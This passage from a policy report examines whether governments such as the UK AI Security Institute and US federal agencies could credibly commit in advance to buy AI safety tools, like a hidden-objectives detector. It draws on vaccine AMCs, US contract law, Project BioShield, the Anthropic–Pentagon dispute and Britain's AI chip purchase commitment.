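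A firm with a nearly finished product needs little confidence that the buyer will pay. In the example of the hidden-objectives detector, the developer had to be 73% sure of being paid. If the tool were one year from delivery instead of three, and had a 95% chance of working instead of 40%, the break-even level would fall to about 16%, even with $20 million of work remaining. GSK and Pfizer also had other markets. Boston Consulting Group expected Gavi countries to provide only 12% of worldwide sales between 2013 and 2025. The firms' investment therefore shows that they had at least modest trust in the AMC, and they may have had much more.

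The pilot provides little evidence about developers who start at an earlier stage. Two other manufacturers had registered publicly by 2010, and neither had a qualifying vaccine until the Serum Institute's passed the WHO's checks in December 2019. The institute also had grant funding from the Gates Foundation, so it did not rely on the AMC alone. But the firms with early-stage vaccines faced serious technical and regulatory problems that trust in a buyer could not solve. Manufacturers interviewed for the final evaluation did not report that the AMC had spurred their research. This is discouraging, though Gavi countries made up only about a tenth of the world market by value.

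A buyer of AI safety tools could copy the financial half of this arrangement almost unchanged, since a signed grant agreement and a strong balance sheet work the same way for any product. The standard would be harder to copy. The committee could use the WHO's existing system for approving vaccines, and a rule that the standard may only loosen was tolerable because the target strains could be listed in advance. A detector of hidden objectives has to work on models that don't exist yet. If its standard could never tighten, the buyer might have to pay for a tool that fails on newer models, and if it could, the developer would again have to trust the buyer's good faith. As a compromise, the buyer could fix the pass mark and the adjudicator in advance but let the adjudicator choose test models from those current at delivery, with users paying part of the price. The developer would then bear more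 technical risk, so the buyer would have to offer more. The AMC's clearest success was also in getting firms to build factories, which software hardly needs.

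## Could a government AI safety institute make the promise?

The vaccine donors could rely on the World Health Organization to judge whether a product worked. The closest equivalent for AI is a government AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches ways to make them safer. An institute would understand a detector of hidden objectives better than almost any other buyer outside the frontier AI companies. But its ability to pay in three years is much less certain, because these institutes are young and governments keep reorganizing them.

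### Britain's institute and its changes of owner

UK AISI opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. It was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and had no legal existence separate from the ministry.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and scrapped DSIT in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the responsibilities moving to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a ministers' letter in September placed the institute more precisely, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's own staff with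 core parts of the Cabinet Office. On 30 November the institute's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on a web page whose footer still described the institute as part of DSIT.

If the institute had signed a purchase commitment in 2025, the contract would probably have survived these changes, since the government would still owe the money whichever department was responsible for it. The developer would more likely have faced a delay. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes a consultant who works closely with the government and had given up on getting anything done before September or October. A single reorganisation would still do the developer only limited harm. In the worked example, a payment that arrives three months late raises the break-even belief from 73%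 to about 76%.

The developer would also have lost familiar contacts. Jade Leung, who played a leading role in setting up the institute, left her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The institute is, however, closer to power than it has ever been. On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the directors' letter aloud to MPs and called for "a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls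 for global action* (2026). This is a very clear official statement that better tools are needed, but nobody has promised to buy any because of the letter.

No Act of Parliament establishes UK AISI, so a prime minister could merge or close it as quickly as Burnham closed DSIT. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Byrne, describes how this also limits the institute's work. The institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see new models before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when the two disagree about a risk. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to demand access to models.

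A government department can sign a purchase contract without a special statute, but a detector that reads a model's internal activity is useless to a buyer without access to that activity. If the frontier AI companies withdrew their cooperation in the second year of a three-year project, UK AISI would owe a large sum for a tool it could no longer use, and would have a strong reason to try to get out of the contract.

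### How far ahead the money runs

In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published research budgets running to March 2030. It allocated UK AISI £240 million over the four years from April 2026, or £60 million a year, down from £66 million in 2025/26. This was the department's first multi-year research budget since 2022, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025).

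That is a comfortable horizon for public research, but it is shorter than the five years a good score requires. If a developer signed in January 2027 and took three years to build the detector, it would be ready in January 2030. UK AISI would then have less than three months of planned funding left, and none for the years of service that follow.

The plans could also change. DSIT said its figures "should be treated as a guide", and that it would move money between years and cut investment that was not delivering results. It described the institute's £60 million a year as funding to maintain current operations, so little would be left for large purchases. The $100 million promise in the worked example is more than UK AISI's planned annual budget.

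UK AISI could plausibly afford to make the promise for a smaller tool. Suppose a testing product costs $2 million to develop instead of $20 million, is worth $1 million without the buyer, and otherwise resembles the detector. A developer that is 95% sure of being paid would then need a promise of about $8 million. This is perhaps £6 million, or a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget.

Its budget is also growing. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half of its four-year plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards. It does not say how many years the money covers, although it specifies £10 million "per year" for a separate programme on AI and jobs. If the institute received the £120 million in equal parts over the three financial years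 from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year. Spreading the money over a longer period would add less each year but would fund the institute further ahead, which matters more for a purchase commitment.

Even the existing plan may not last until 2030. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published four days later, refers to a future 10 Year Plan and another spending review, either of which could reset departments' budgets.

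Yet the British state can promise money years ahead. In DSIT's plans, the budget of the Met Office, the national weather service, rises from £327 million to £456 million in 2027/28 and falls to £337 million the year after. The temporary rise is due to a contractual commitment to make a milestone payment on a supercomputer. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* describes a commitment to buy large-scale quantum computers in the early 2030s, after the published research budgets end. UK AISI lacks a signed contract of this kind and a minister willing to authorise one.

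The government also tends to use bodies other than UK AISI when it sets out to buy from AI start-ups. Its £100 million procurement scheme for British AI firms belongs to a separate programme, Sovereign AI, according to the UK government's *100 million competition to back british ai companies to fix public services*. October's announcement put a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cyber security innovators under a new National Cyber Shield.

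### The Alignment Project

UK AISI has funded outside research mainly through the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and grew to £27 million as other funders joined, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders and the Canadian and Australian institutes also contributed.

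Demand far exceeded the money available. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some winners also received computing time and help from the institute's researchers. One project, from the non-profit LawZero, is a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another is a study by economists at Yale and MIT of how incentives affect AI behaviour.

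This shows that UK AISI can judge technical proposals at scale and that companies and foreign governments will trust it with their money, but not that it can buy a product. Even the largest grant was a small fraction of what the detector would cost. The programme offers introductions to private investors who might back commercial versions, but those investors would still ask who would buy them.

The institute's change of plans for a second round is more revealing. When it announced the 60 awards, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. It later warned on the project's page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The reorganisation may have interfered, or the staff may have decided that 60 projects were enough to supervise.

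Nobody broke a contract, and researchers who already had grants lost nothing. But a laboratory that hired someone in the spring to prepare a summer bid had relied on a public statement that proved wrong within months. On this evidence, a developer should give almost no weight to UK AISI's stated plans for next year unless it has signed an agreement. That is a harsh conclusion to draw from one grant round, and a firmer record could change it, but there is no better evidence yet of how the institute treats its promises.

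### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has gone through sharper political changes. It began as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and was placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration renamed the institute later that year. Axios reported that observers expected it to move away from safety and towards speeding up AI. In 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly forced out after four days, and Chris Fall took over.

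Its testing work grew anyway. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first two agreements, made in August 2024, which would give the institute access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of companies to five. CAISI has also published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for public comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

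So an administration that disliked the institute's original purpose still found its tests useful. A promise to buy better testing tools might have survived the change of president for the same reason, while a promise tied to one party's idea of AI safety might not have. The Commerce Department also said it had renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan. These were memorandums of understanding, which set out how two parties intend to work together, so they were easier to change than a purchase contract would be. Still, a small tool developer would be less able than OpenAI to resist a request for new terms.

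CAISI would also find it harder to promise money. It depends on NIST's funding from Congress, which usually comes a year at a time, and US spending law restricts what any federal agency can commit beyond that. Searches up to early December 2026 did not find CAISI's current budget or staff numbers, or any advance order for a safety tool. Unless a law gave CAISI multi-year funding, a developer would have to treat it as a knowledgeable adviser to some other buyer.

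### The EU and Canada

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office has a law to enforce. It is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. This gives it a firmer legal basis than UK AISI has. As a regulator, it can also create customers for a tool by expecting companies to show that their models are safe. The EU plans its spending in seven-year frameworks, which would suit a purchase commitment made at the start of a cycle. But the current framework ends in 2027, and DSIT noted in October 2025 that the budgets of the next EU research programmes were still uncertain and open to negotiation.

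Canada's institute has helped pay for the Alignment Project, so it can at least contribute to a joint fund run from another country. This is useful for a small institute that could not support a large order alone. But the fund paid only for research grants, and the searches found no current budget for Canada's institute or the AI Office.

### Better as a judge than as a buyer?

One argument for letting an institute buy is that its staff could judge the tools. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to leading models. Few other public buyers could tell whether a detector that scores well on planted objectives also finds anything in a real model. An institute would also use the tool, so it would quickly notice if a product met the specification but didn't help in practice.

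But an institute needs only a few copies of the detector. The safety benefit depends largely on whether frontier AI companies use it on their own models, and UK AISI and CAISI cannot require them to. A larger buyer could pay for licences for many companies, as Gavi paid for vaccines for many countries, but an institute with a budget of £60 million or even £100 million a year would struggle to.

A buyer with expertise could also copy a tool instead of paying for it. UK AISI's researchers might be able to do this with a finished detector, because they already work on safeguards and on methods for controlling AI systems. A public institute would probably be less inclined to do this than a company that wants to save money, and its leaders would worry about their reputation with start-ups. Still, a developer should want the contract to require the institute to pay the full price even if it builds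 its own detector.

The most serious objection is that an institute that bought a tool would probably also decide whether the tool qualified. The vaccine scheme kept these jobs separate. If UK AISI were short of money in 2030, it could avoid paying by reading an ambiguous standard strictly. The developer could doubt its officials even if they were honest.

An institute that only judged the tools, and left payment to someone else, would have no financial reason to reject them. It could still use its best assets, its staff and its access to models. It would also need much less money, since testing a finished detector costs far less than the detector itself. Governments already ask these bodies to do similar work. NIST has set measurement standards for more than 120 years, and part of the new British funding is for technical standards. The Commons committee lists the lack of independent checks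 on safety claims among the ten gaps it identified.

A developer would still have reasons to worry about such a judge. UK AISI depends on frontier AI companies for access, and several help fund its grants. A good detector might find something embarrassing in one of their models. There is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, but a developer about to spend $20 million will consider the possibility. A statutory right to test models would remove much of the problem, because the companies could no longer respond to an unwelcome result by refusing access.

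Legislation might help tool developers more than any purchase an institute could afford. The committee also suggests legally requiring AI developers to prevent harm. If that requirement led enough companies to buy detectors, tool developers might not need a promise from anyone to buy them.

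## How firmly can a US federal agency promise to buy?

The US federal government spends more than $700 billion a year on contracts, so $100 million for a tool that detects hidden objectives in AI systems would be a small order. Suppliers rarely doubt that the government will pay for goods it has accepted. A tool developer faces more risk in the years before delivery, because US law restricts what officials can promise before Congress provides the money and lets the government end most contracts early at low cost.

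### Money that Congress has not yet provided

The Treasury can pay out only what Congress has appropriated. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that the Antideficiency Act bars federal employees from spending more than that. The Act also bars them from signing a contract to pay money before an appropriation exists, unless another law allows it. An official who deliberately violates the Act can face two years in prison, although prosecutors do not appear ever to have brought such a charge.

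How long an appropriation lasts matters as much as its size. An agency can generally use one-year money only for that year's needs. CAISI, which depends on NIST's mostly annual funding, could not sign a contract in 2027 committing $100 million of its 2030 budget. It could promise to pay "subject to the availability of appropriations", but then the developer would bear the risk that Congress provides nothing. Congress can remove that risk by appropriating money that stays available for ten years, or until the agency spends it.

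### Multi-year contracts

Congress has made a partial exception for contracts that cover several years. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, contains the details. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR in April 2025, and agencies are using interim text while the government drafts permanent rules. The rewrite kept the five-year limit on multi-year contracts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

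The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, requires an agency that signs a multi-year contract to set aside either the full cost of the contract or the cost of the first year plus whatever it would owe if the contract ended early. If money for a later year does not arrive, the agency cancels the rest of the contract and pays a cancellation charge. The charge covers start-up costs that the supplier expected to recover over the full term, such as early design work, special equipment and staff training. The contract sets a maximum charge for each year, called the cancellation ceiling, which falls as the supplier completes the work. A civilian agency that wants a ceiling above $20 million must notify Congress and wait 31 days before awarding the contract.

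A multi-year contract suits a product that already exists much better than one that still has to be invented. If a detector takes three years to build, a five-year contract leaves only two years of purchases. The Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard can sign multi-year supply contracts only if the design is stable and the technical risks are not excessive, and a tool with a 40% chance of working would hardly qualify. Other civilian agencies face an easier test. They mainly have to show that their need is reasonably firm and will continue.

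Many agencies instead use options, which let them buy more at an agreed price but don't oblige them to. Before an agency uses an option, an official must confirm that funds are available and that the price is still fair. A contract for $10 million with $90 million of options therefore commits the agency to spend only $10 million, even if the press release cites the full $100 million.

### Termination for convenience

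The government can usually end a contract even if it has the money and the supplier isn't at fault. This right, called termination for convenience, grew out of wartime, when the army needed to stop buying weapons it no longer wanted. The supplier recovers its costs on the work done so far, a reasonable profit on that work, and the expense of winding up, but not the profit it expected on the rest. The reasoning is that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for work that nobody will do.

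A private buyer that cancelled in the same way would normally owe the developer's lost profit as damages. The difference is small for a developer that sells by the hour, but profit is most of what was promised to a developer that spends its own money on a risky tool, because the profit from its few successes has to cover the losses on its failures.

Leaving the termination clause out of the contract does not protect the supplier. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a federal court treated an Army housing contract as if it included the clause and denied the builder its expected profit. Courts overturn a termination only for bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, which suppliers can rarely prove.

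The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has mostly changed the procedure. In June 2026, the government proposed permanent versions of 20 parts of the FAR, including the one on terminations. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* notes that, under the terminations proposal, suppliers would have 90 days to claim a settlement, down from a year, and audits of those claims would become optional. A start-up with no government accountant could easily miss the shorter deadline. The proposals would also make any FAR section not required by statute expire after four years unless officials renew it, so a developer planning a second contract in the 2030s can't be sure which rules it will face.

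### Agreements outside the usual rules

Congress lets some agencies, including the Pentagon, NASA and the health department, sign "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The two sides can negotiate almost everything, so a developer could ask for a large cancellation fee or a limit on the grounds on which the agency may withdraw. But the Antideficiency Act still applies, so the agency needs money for whatever it promises.

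The government used one of these agreements to make what was nearly an advance purchase commitment. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, on delivery and only if regulators authorised it. Pfizer had paid for its own development without federal grants. The vaccine worked, and the government paid. This was an easier test of the government's ability to commit than the detector would be, because Congress had already provided emergency money, delivery was months away, and both sides accepted the regulator that judged the vaccine.

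Other agreements of this type promise much less. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed one with Anthropic for up to $200 million over two years, but it did not have to spend anything close to that.

### Two promises that Congress tried to escape

Congress can also disrupt an agency's contract, either by passing a law that makes it impossible to perform or by refusing to fund it. Suppliers have won Supreme Court cases over both.

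*United States v. Winstar* (1996) arose from the collapse of American savings banks in the 1980s. Regulators could not afford to pay off every failed bank's depositors, so they persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones. In return, the buyers could count supervisory goodwill towards the capital the law required them to hold. This accounting asset was roughly the amount by which the failed bank's liabilities exceeded its assets. Glendale Federal, for example, took over a Florida bank whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. In 1989 Congress ended this treatment, which left many of the buyers short of capital, and regulators seized two of the three that brought the case.

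The court held, by seven votes to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress was free to change banking law, but the regulators had agreed that the government would bear the cost if it did. The justices left lower courts to set the amounts. A trial judge awarded Glendale $909 million in 1999, but an appeal court threw out more than half of it, and the bank ended up with $381 million in 2004, 15 years after the breach. That sum covered losses from relying on the promise, but not lost profit.

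In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that health insurers could sue the government for money a law had promised them, even though they had no signed contract. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, said that for three years the government "shall pay" insurers part of their losses on new insurance markets, according to a formula. Congress later barred the health department from using its main accounts for these payments, which left insurers about $12 billion short. The court held that the law had created a debt that did not depend on an appropriation, and that Congress had never repealed it. The Antideficiency Act did not block the claim, because it restrains officials, not Congress. The insurers could be paid from a permanent fund for court judgments instead of the annual budget.

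The banks won because of an agreement about who carried the risk, and the insurers won because of two words in a statute. Both groups had already done what the government wanted, unlike a developer that is halfway through building a detector.

These and related cases give a fairly clear idea of what different phrases are worth:

| Wording | Value to a developer |
|---|---|
| "The agency intends to buy" | None in court |
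| "Up to $100 million" | Only the minimum order, if the contract has one |
| "Subject to the availability of appropriations" | The agency owes nothing if Congress provides no money. If Congress provides a large enough unrestricted sum, the agency cannot refuse because it spent the money on something else |
| "The agency shall pay $X for each licence of a tool that passes", in a statute | A debt once the tool passes, even without an appropriation, but Congress can repeal it before then |
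| "The government bears the cost of any change in law", in a contract | Damages if a later law prevents payment |

The table's third entry reflects *Cherokee Nation v. Leavitt* (2005), in which tribes recovered the costs of running health services even though the government argued that it lacked the funds. The person who signs must also have authority to make the promise. A president's speech about buying safety tools would not be binding, and courts do not hold the government to promises that exceed an official's authority.

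### Project BioShield

The closest American precedent for a long-term purchase fund is Project BioShield. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the government wanted vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack. These had almost no other customers, like a detector that only a few frontier AI companies would use. Congress appropriated $5.6 billion for the ten years to September 2013. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 let the health department sign contracts for products up to eight years from approval, with payment mainly on delivery.

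This did very well on the budget horizon test, because a firm that signed in 2005 knew that the money for its contract already existed and would still be there in 2012.

In the first large contract, signed in November 2004, the department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable, and regulators stopped a planned trial in November 2006. The department cancelled the contract the next month because VaxGen had missed its deadline for starting that trial. Since the cancellation was for the supplier's failure, VaxGen had no right to the settlement that follows a termination for convenience. In 2008 VaxGen sold the vaccine to a rival, Emergent BioSolutions, for $2 million, plus up to $8 million if development went well.

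This was more complicated than a broken promise. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2007 that the department had signed when the vaccine was at a very early stage and that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks. It also found that important requirements for using the vaccine in an emergency were unknown when the contract began. A firm can't estimate the cost of passing a test that the regulator hasn't written yet, and the developer of a detector would be in much the same position.

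Other suppliers did get paid. Human Genome Sciences delivered 20,000 courses of an anthrax treatment under an order worth about $165 million, and Bavarian Nordic delivered 20 million doses of smallpox vaccine under a contract worth about $500 million. Both firms had to finish difficult products before collecting most of the money, which is good evidence that developers trusted the government. After VaxGen, Congress also allowed more milestone payments, which matter because a small company may run out of cash before delivery even if it trusts the government completely.

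The fund was less secure than the contracts. Over the decade Congress moved or withdrew about $2.3 billion of the $5.6 billion, much of it to pay for earlier research. Congress took money that the department had not yet committed, so firms with signed contracts lost nothing, but firms that had started work in the hope of a later contract were not protected.

When the ten years ended, Congress authorised another $2.8 billion for the following five years, but an authorisation only permits later appropriations and doesn't guarantee them. Congress went back to appropriating the money annually, starting with $255 million for 2014. The yearly sums have since grown, and the programme still buys, but a firm starting a five-year project now has to guess how much Congress will appropriate in each of those years. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials, has called for a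 return to multi-year funding.

### The vaccine cancellations of 2025

BioShield's contracts mostly survived changes of government, but several later vaccine contracts did not. In July 2024 and January 2025, the Biden administration awarded Moderna a total of $766 million to develop mRNA vaccines against pandemic influenza, including bird flu. The agreement also gave the government the right to buy doses. In May 2025 the health department, now under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled the agreement on the same day that Moderna announced encouraging early trial results. It said that mRNA technology was still under-tested and that continuing was not scientifically or ethically justifiable.

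In August the department announced that it was winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. Kennedy said the vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to safer and broader approaches. Many vaccine researchers disagreed, citing strong evidence that the vaccines protect against severe disease. The department let a few nearly finished projects run to completion.

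These were mainly development contracts, a form of push funding, so the firms did not lose a promised payment for a finished product. They are still relevant because the department did not accuse the firms of failing to perform. Although the money had already been appropriated, the department ended the contracts because its new head disagreed with the previous one about the technology.

In December 2025, CEPI, an international vaccine fund, offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial, about 7% of the funding Moderna had lost. A secretary of commerce who doubted that hidden objectives were a serious danger could cancel a detector contract just as easily.

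### What the Anthropic dispute tells other suppliers

The government can also exclude a company from future business. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions but refused to lift those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and formally designated it as one under two laws the following week.

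The official reasons came mainly from a memorandum by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, who argued that Anthropic could alter or disable its models during a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael also cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. He complained as well that the company had become hostile in the press.

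Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, as the two laws required, and the results conflict. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the first designation unlawful (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin held that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. This law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had also written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

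In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two to one. The 2018 law has a broader definition, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Anthropic could shape how each new version behaved, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the refused contract term led to the designation, not Anthropic's opinions about AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its own terms.

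In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

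The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is worrying as an example of hold-up. Anthropic had worked under similar restrictions for about two years and had passed an 18-month security vetting. The Pentagon then asked for new terms and attached a penalty much larger than the loss of the contract. The dispute doesn't show that the government fails to pay for what it has agreed to buy. Even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it wanted, so a complete victory for Anthropic would not have restored the $200 million agreement.

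That penalty also affected Anthropic's business with other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. A small tool developer could not survive a proportionate loss. In the investment condition, M is what a tool is worth if the promised buyer backs out. A buyer that can frighten away other customers as it backs out can also lower M.

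Some safety tools look more exposed than ordinary software. A monitor that blocks an AI agent's dangerous actions is designed to withhold a function, and its maker has to update it as models change. If the maker also refused to let an agency switch it off in certain uses, the appeals court's reasoning could plausibly apply. A detector that only produces a report carries less risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for any technology firm selling to the national security agencies. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, is not a neutral source, but Henderson raised a similar concern about whichever company replaces Anthropic.

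Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. This may also make the Pentagon's promises less reliable, because fear of a bad reputation helps keep a buyer to its word only if disappointed suppliers complain publicly.

One case is limited evidence, particularly when it involved so much personal hostility. The risk is probably small for a firm that doesn't limit how the government uses its tool, and smaller at a civilian agency than at the Pentagon. A firm that does set limits is safest if it agrees on them in the contract, along with a process for settling disagreements, before it spends any money.

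### One promise in three forms

Suppose the government promises $100 million for the detector in the worked example. The developer is spending its $20 million in three equal yearly instalments, and the government withdraws at the end of year two, when the developer has spent $13.3 million.

If a promise to buy was only a line in the president's budget request and the purchase falls through, the developer recovers nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends federal advance market commitments for interpretability and describes the steps involved. The White House would first name interpretability as a priority in its research strategy. The budget office would then tell agencies to follow the strategy, and agencies would include interpretability in their budget requests. An agency could offer a contract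 only after Congress appropriated the money. A developer that starts work before then is relying on political decisions that may go against it.

A multi-year contract gives the developer a claim to compensation if the government ends the contract early. If Congress withholds the third year's money, the developer can recover its start-up costs up to the contract's ceiling, perhaps the full $13.3 million. If the agency terminates for convenience and allows a 10% profit on the work done, the developer recovers about $14.7 million. Both figures assume that the contract counts development as part of the work. If it only buys finished licences, the agency could argue that the research was the developer's own investment.

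With a ten-year appropriation, what the developer receives if the purchase is cancelled depends on whether the agency has signed a contract. Without one, Congress can take the money back, as it did with part of BioShield's funding, and the developer gets nothing. If the government cancels an ordinary contract, the developer gets the same $14.7 million as before. The long appropriation makes cancellation less likely, because the work doesn't need a new vote each year to continue, but it doesn't raise the compensation.

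The developer could do better under an other transaction agreement in which the agency gives up its right to cancel for convenience. Even then it might recover little more than its costs in year two. To win lost profit, it would have to prove that it would have finished a working tool, and it began with only a 40% chance of doing so. The stronger wording matters far more once the tool exists:

| Form of the promise | Recovery at the end of year two | Recovery if the government withdraws after the tool passes but before any licences are delivered |
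|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Multi-year contract | $13–15 million | $20–22 million, if the ceiling allows |
| Ten-year appropriation, no contract | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ten-year appropriation, ordinary contract | About $15 million | About $22 million |
| Ten-year appropriation, no right to cancel for convenience | Probably at least $13 million | About $100 million |

Under an ordinary contract, the government can wait until the developer has solved the problem, pay a $22 million settlement and keep the other $78 million. The settlement gives the developer some protection. If the developer could also sell the tool elsewhere for $10 million, the confidence it needs in the buyer to break even would fall from 73% to about 65%. But such a low settlement also makes the buyer more likely to back out, and the developer can't reliably estimate how much more likely.

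An agency with other transaction authority could sign the strongest version today if Congress gave it the $100 million in advance. Officials would be reluctant to give up the right to cancel for convenience, which the government has relied on for a century, and to let the money sit unused for three years while managers of other programmes asked for it. Congress could make the decision easier by ordering the agency to pay for any tool that passes and stating that the right to cancel does not apply.

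## What does Britain's commitment to buy new AI chips show?

Britain has come close to making an advance purchase commitment in AI, though for chips rather than safety tools. In November 2025 the government offered to buy up to £100 million of new inference chips, which run trained AI models. In December 2026 it awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three British start-ups. This is the closest any government scheme has come to testing whether AI firms can rely on such a commitment.

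### From announcement to contract

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the offer in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Narayan, 2025). The government would be a "first customer" for chips for public supercomputers, "subject to due diligence", once firms reached a performance benchmark. The letter did not specify the benchmark, a delivery date or the number of winners, so a firm could hardly have sued to enforce it.

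The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, raised the sum to £150 million and promised awards "this summer". It set aside another £250 million for specialised chips that need longer to mature. Both sums are part of the £750 million for a supercomputer for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a pool of public computers for researchers and start-ups. The government's press release of the same day, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, defined advance market commitments as "binding commitments" with technical specifications agreed in advance. The only specification it gave was that the chips must outperform current state-of-the-art hardware.

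That leaves open the date on which a chip must outperform its rivals, which a start-up needs to know. Chipmakers release faster products almost every year, so a chip that beats its rivals in December 2026 may lose to them by early 2028, when the first phase of the new supercomputer should start.

The winners are Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms*, the government did not announce how the money would be split or when the chips would be delivered, and did not explain why the total was £3.2 million under budget. Searches up to early December 2026 did not find the official award notice, or any statement of the benchmark, the payment stages or the government's right to terminate. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how much of the £146.8 million is firmly committed. If the government pays only for working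 chips, the firms carry the technical risk, as they would under an AMC, but if it pays most of the money early, the contracts are closer to grants. The terms may be published in 2027, because the Procurement Act 2023 generally requires departments to publish any contract worth more than £5 million within 90 days of signing it, except for the commercially sensitive parts.

The scheme is also less open than its name suggests. A fourth firm with a better chip cannot claim any of this money and would have to compete for the later £250 million. This helps the three winners, but it made the original promise worth less to a firm deciding in November 2025 whether to invest. Suppose such a firm saw an 80% chance that the scheme would reach the contract stage, a 30% chance of then winning a contract, and a 90% chance of then being paid for a chip that worked. Its overall chance of payment would be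 about 22%, well below the 73% that the developer in the worked example needs. Signing a contract would raise that chance to 90%.

### Durable, or only quick?

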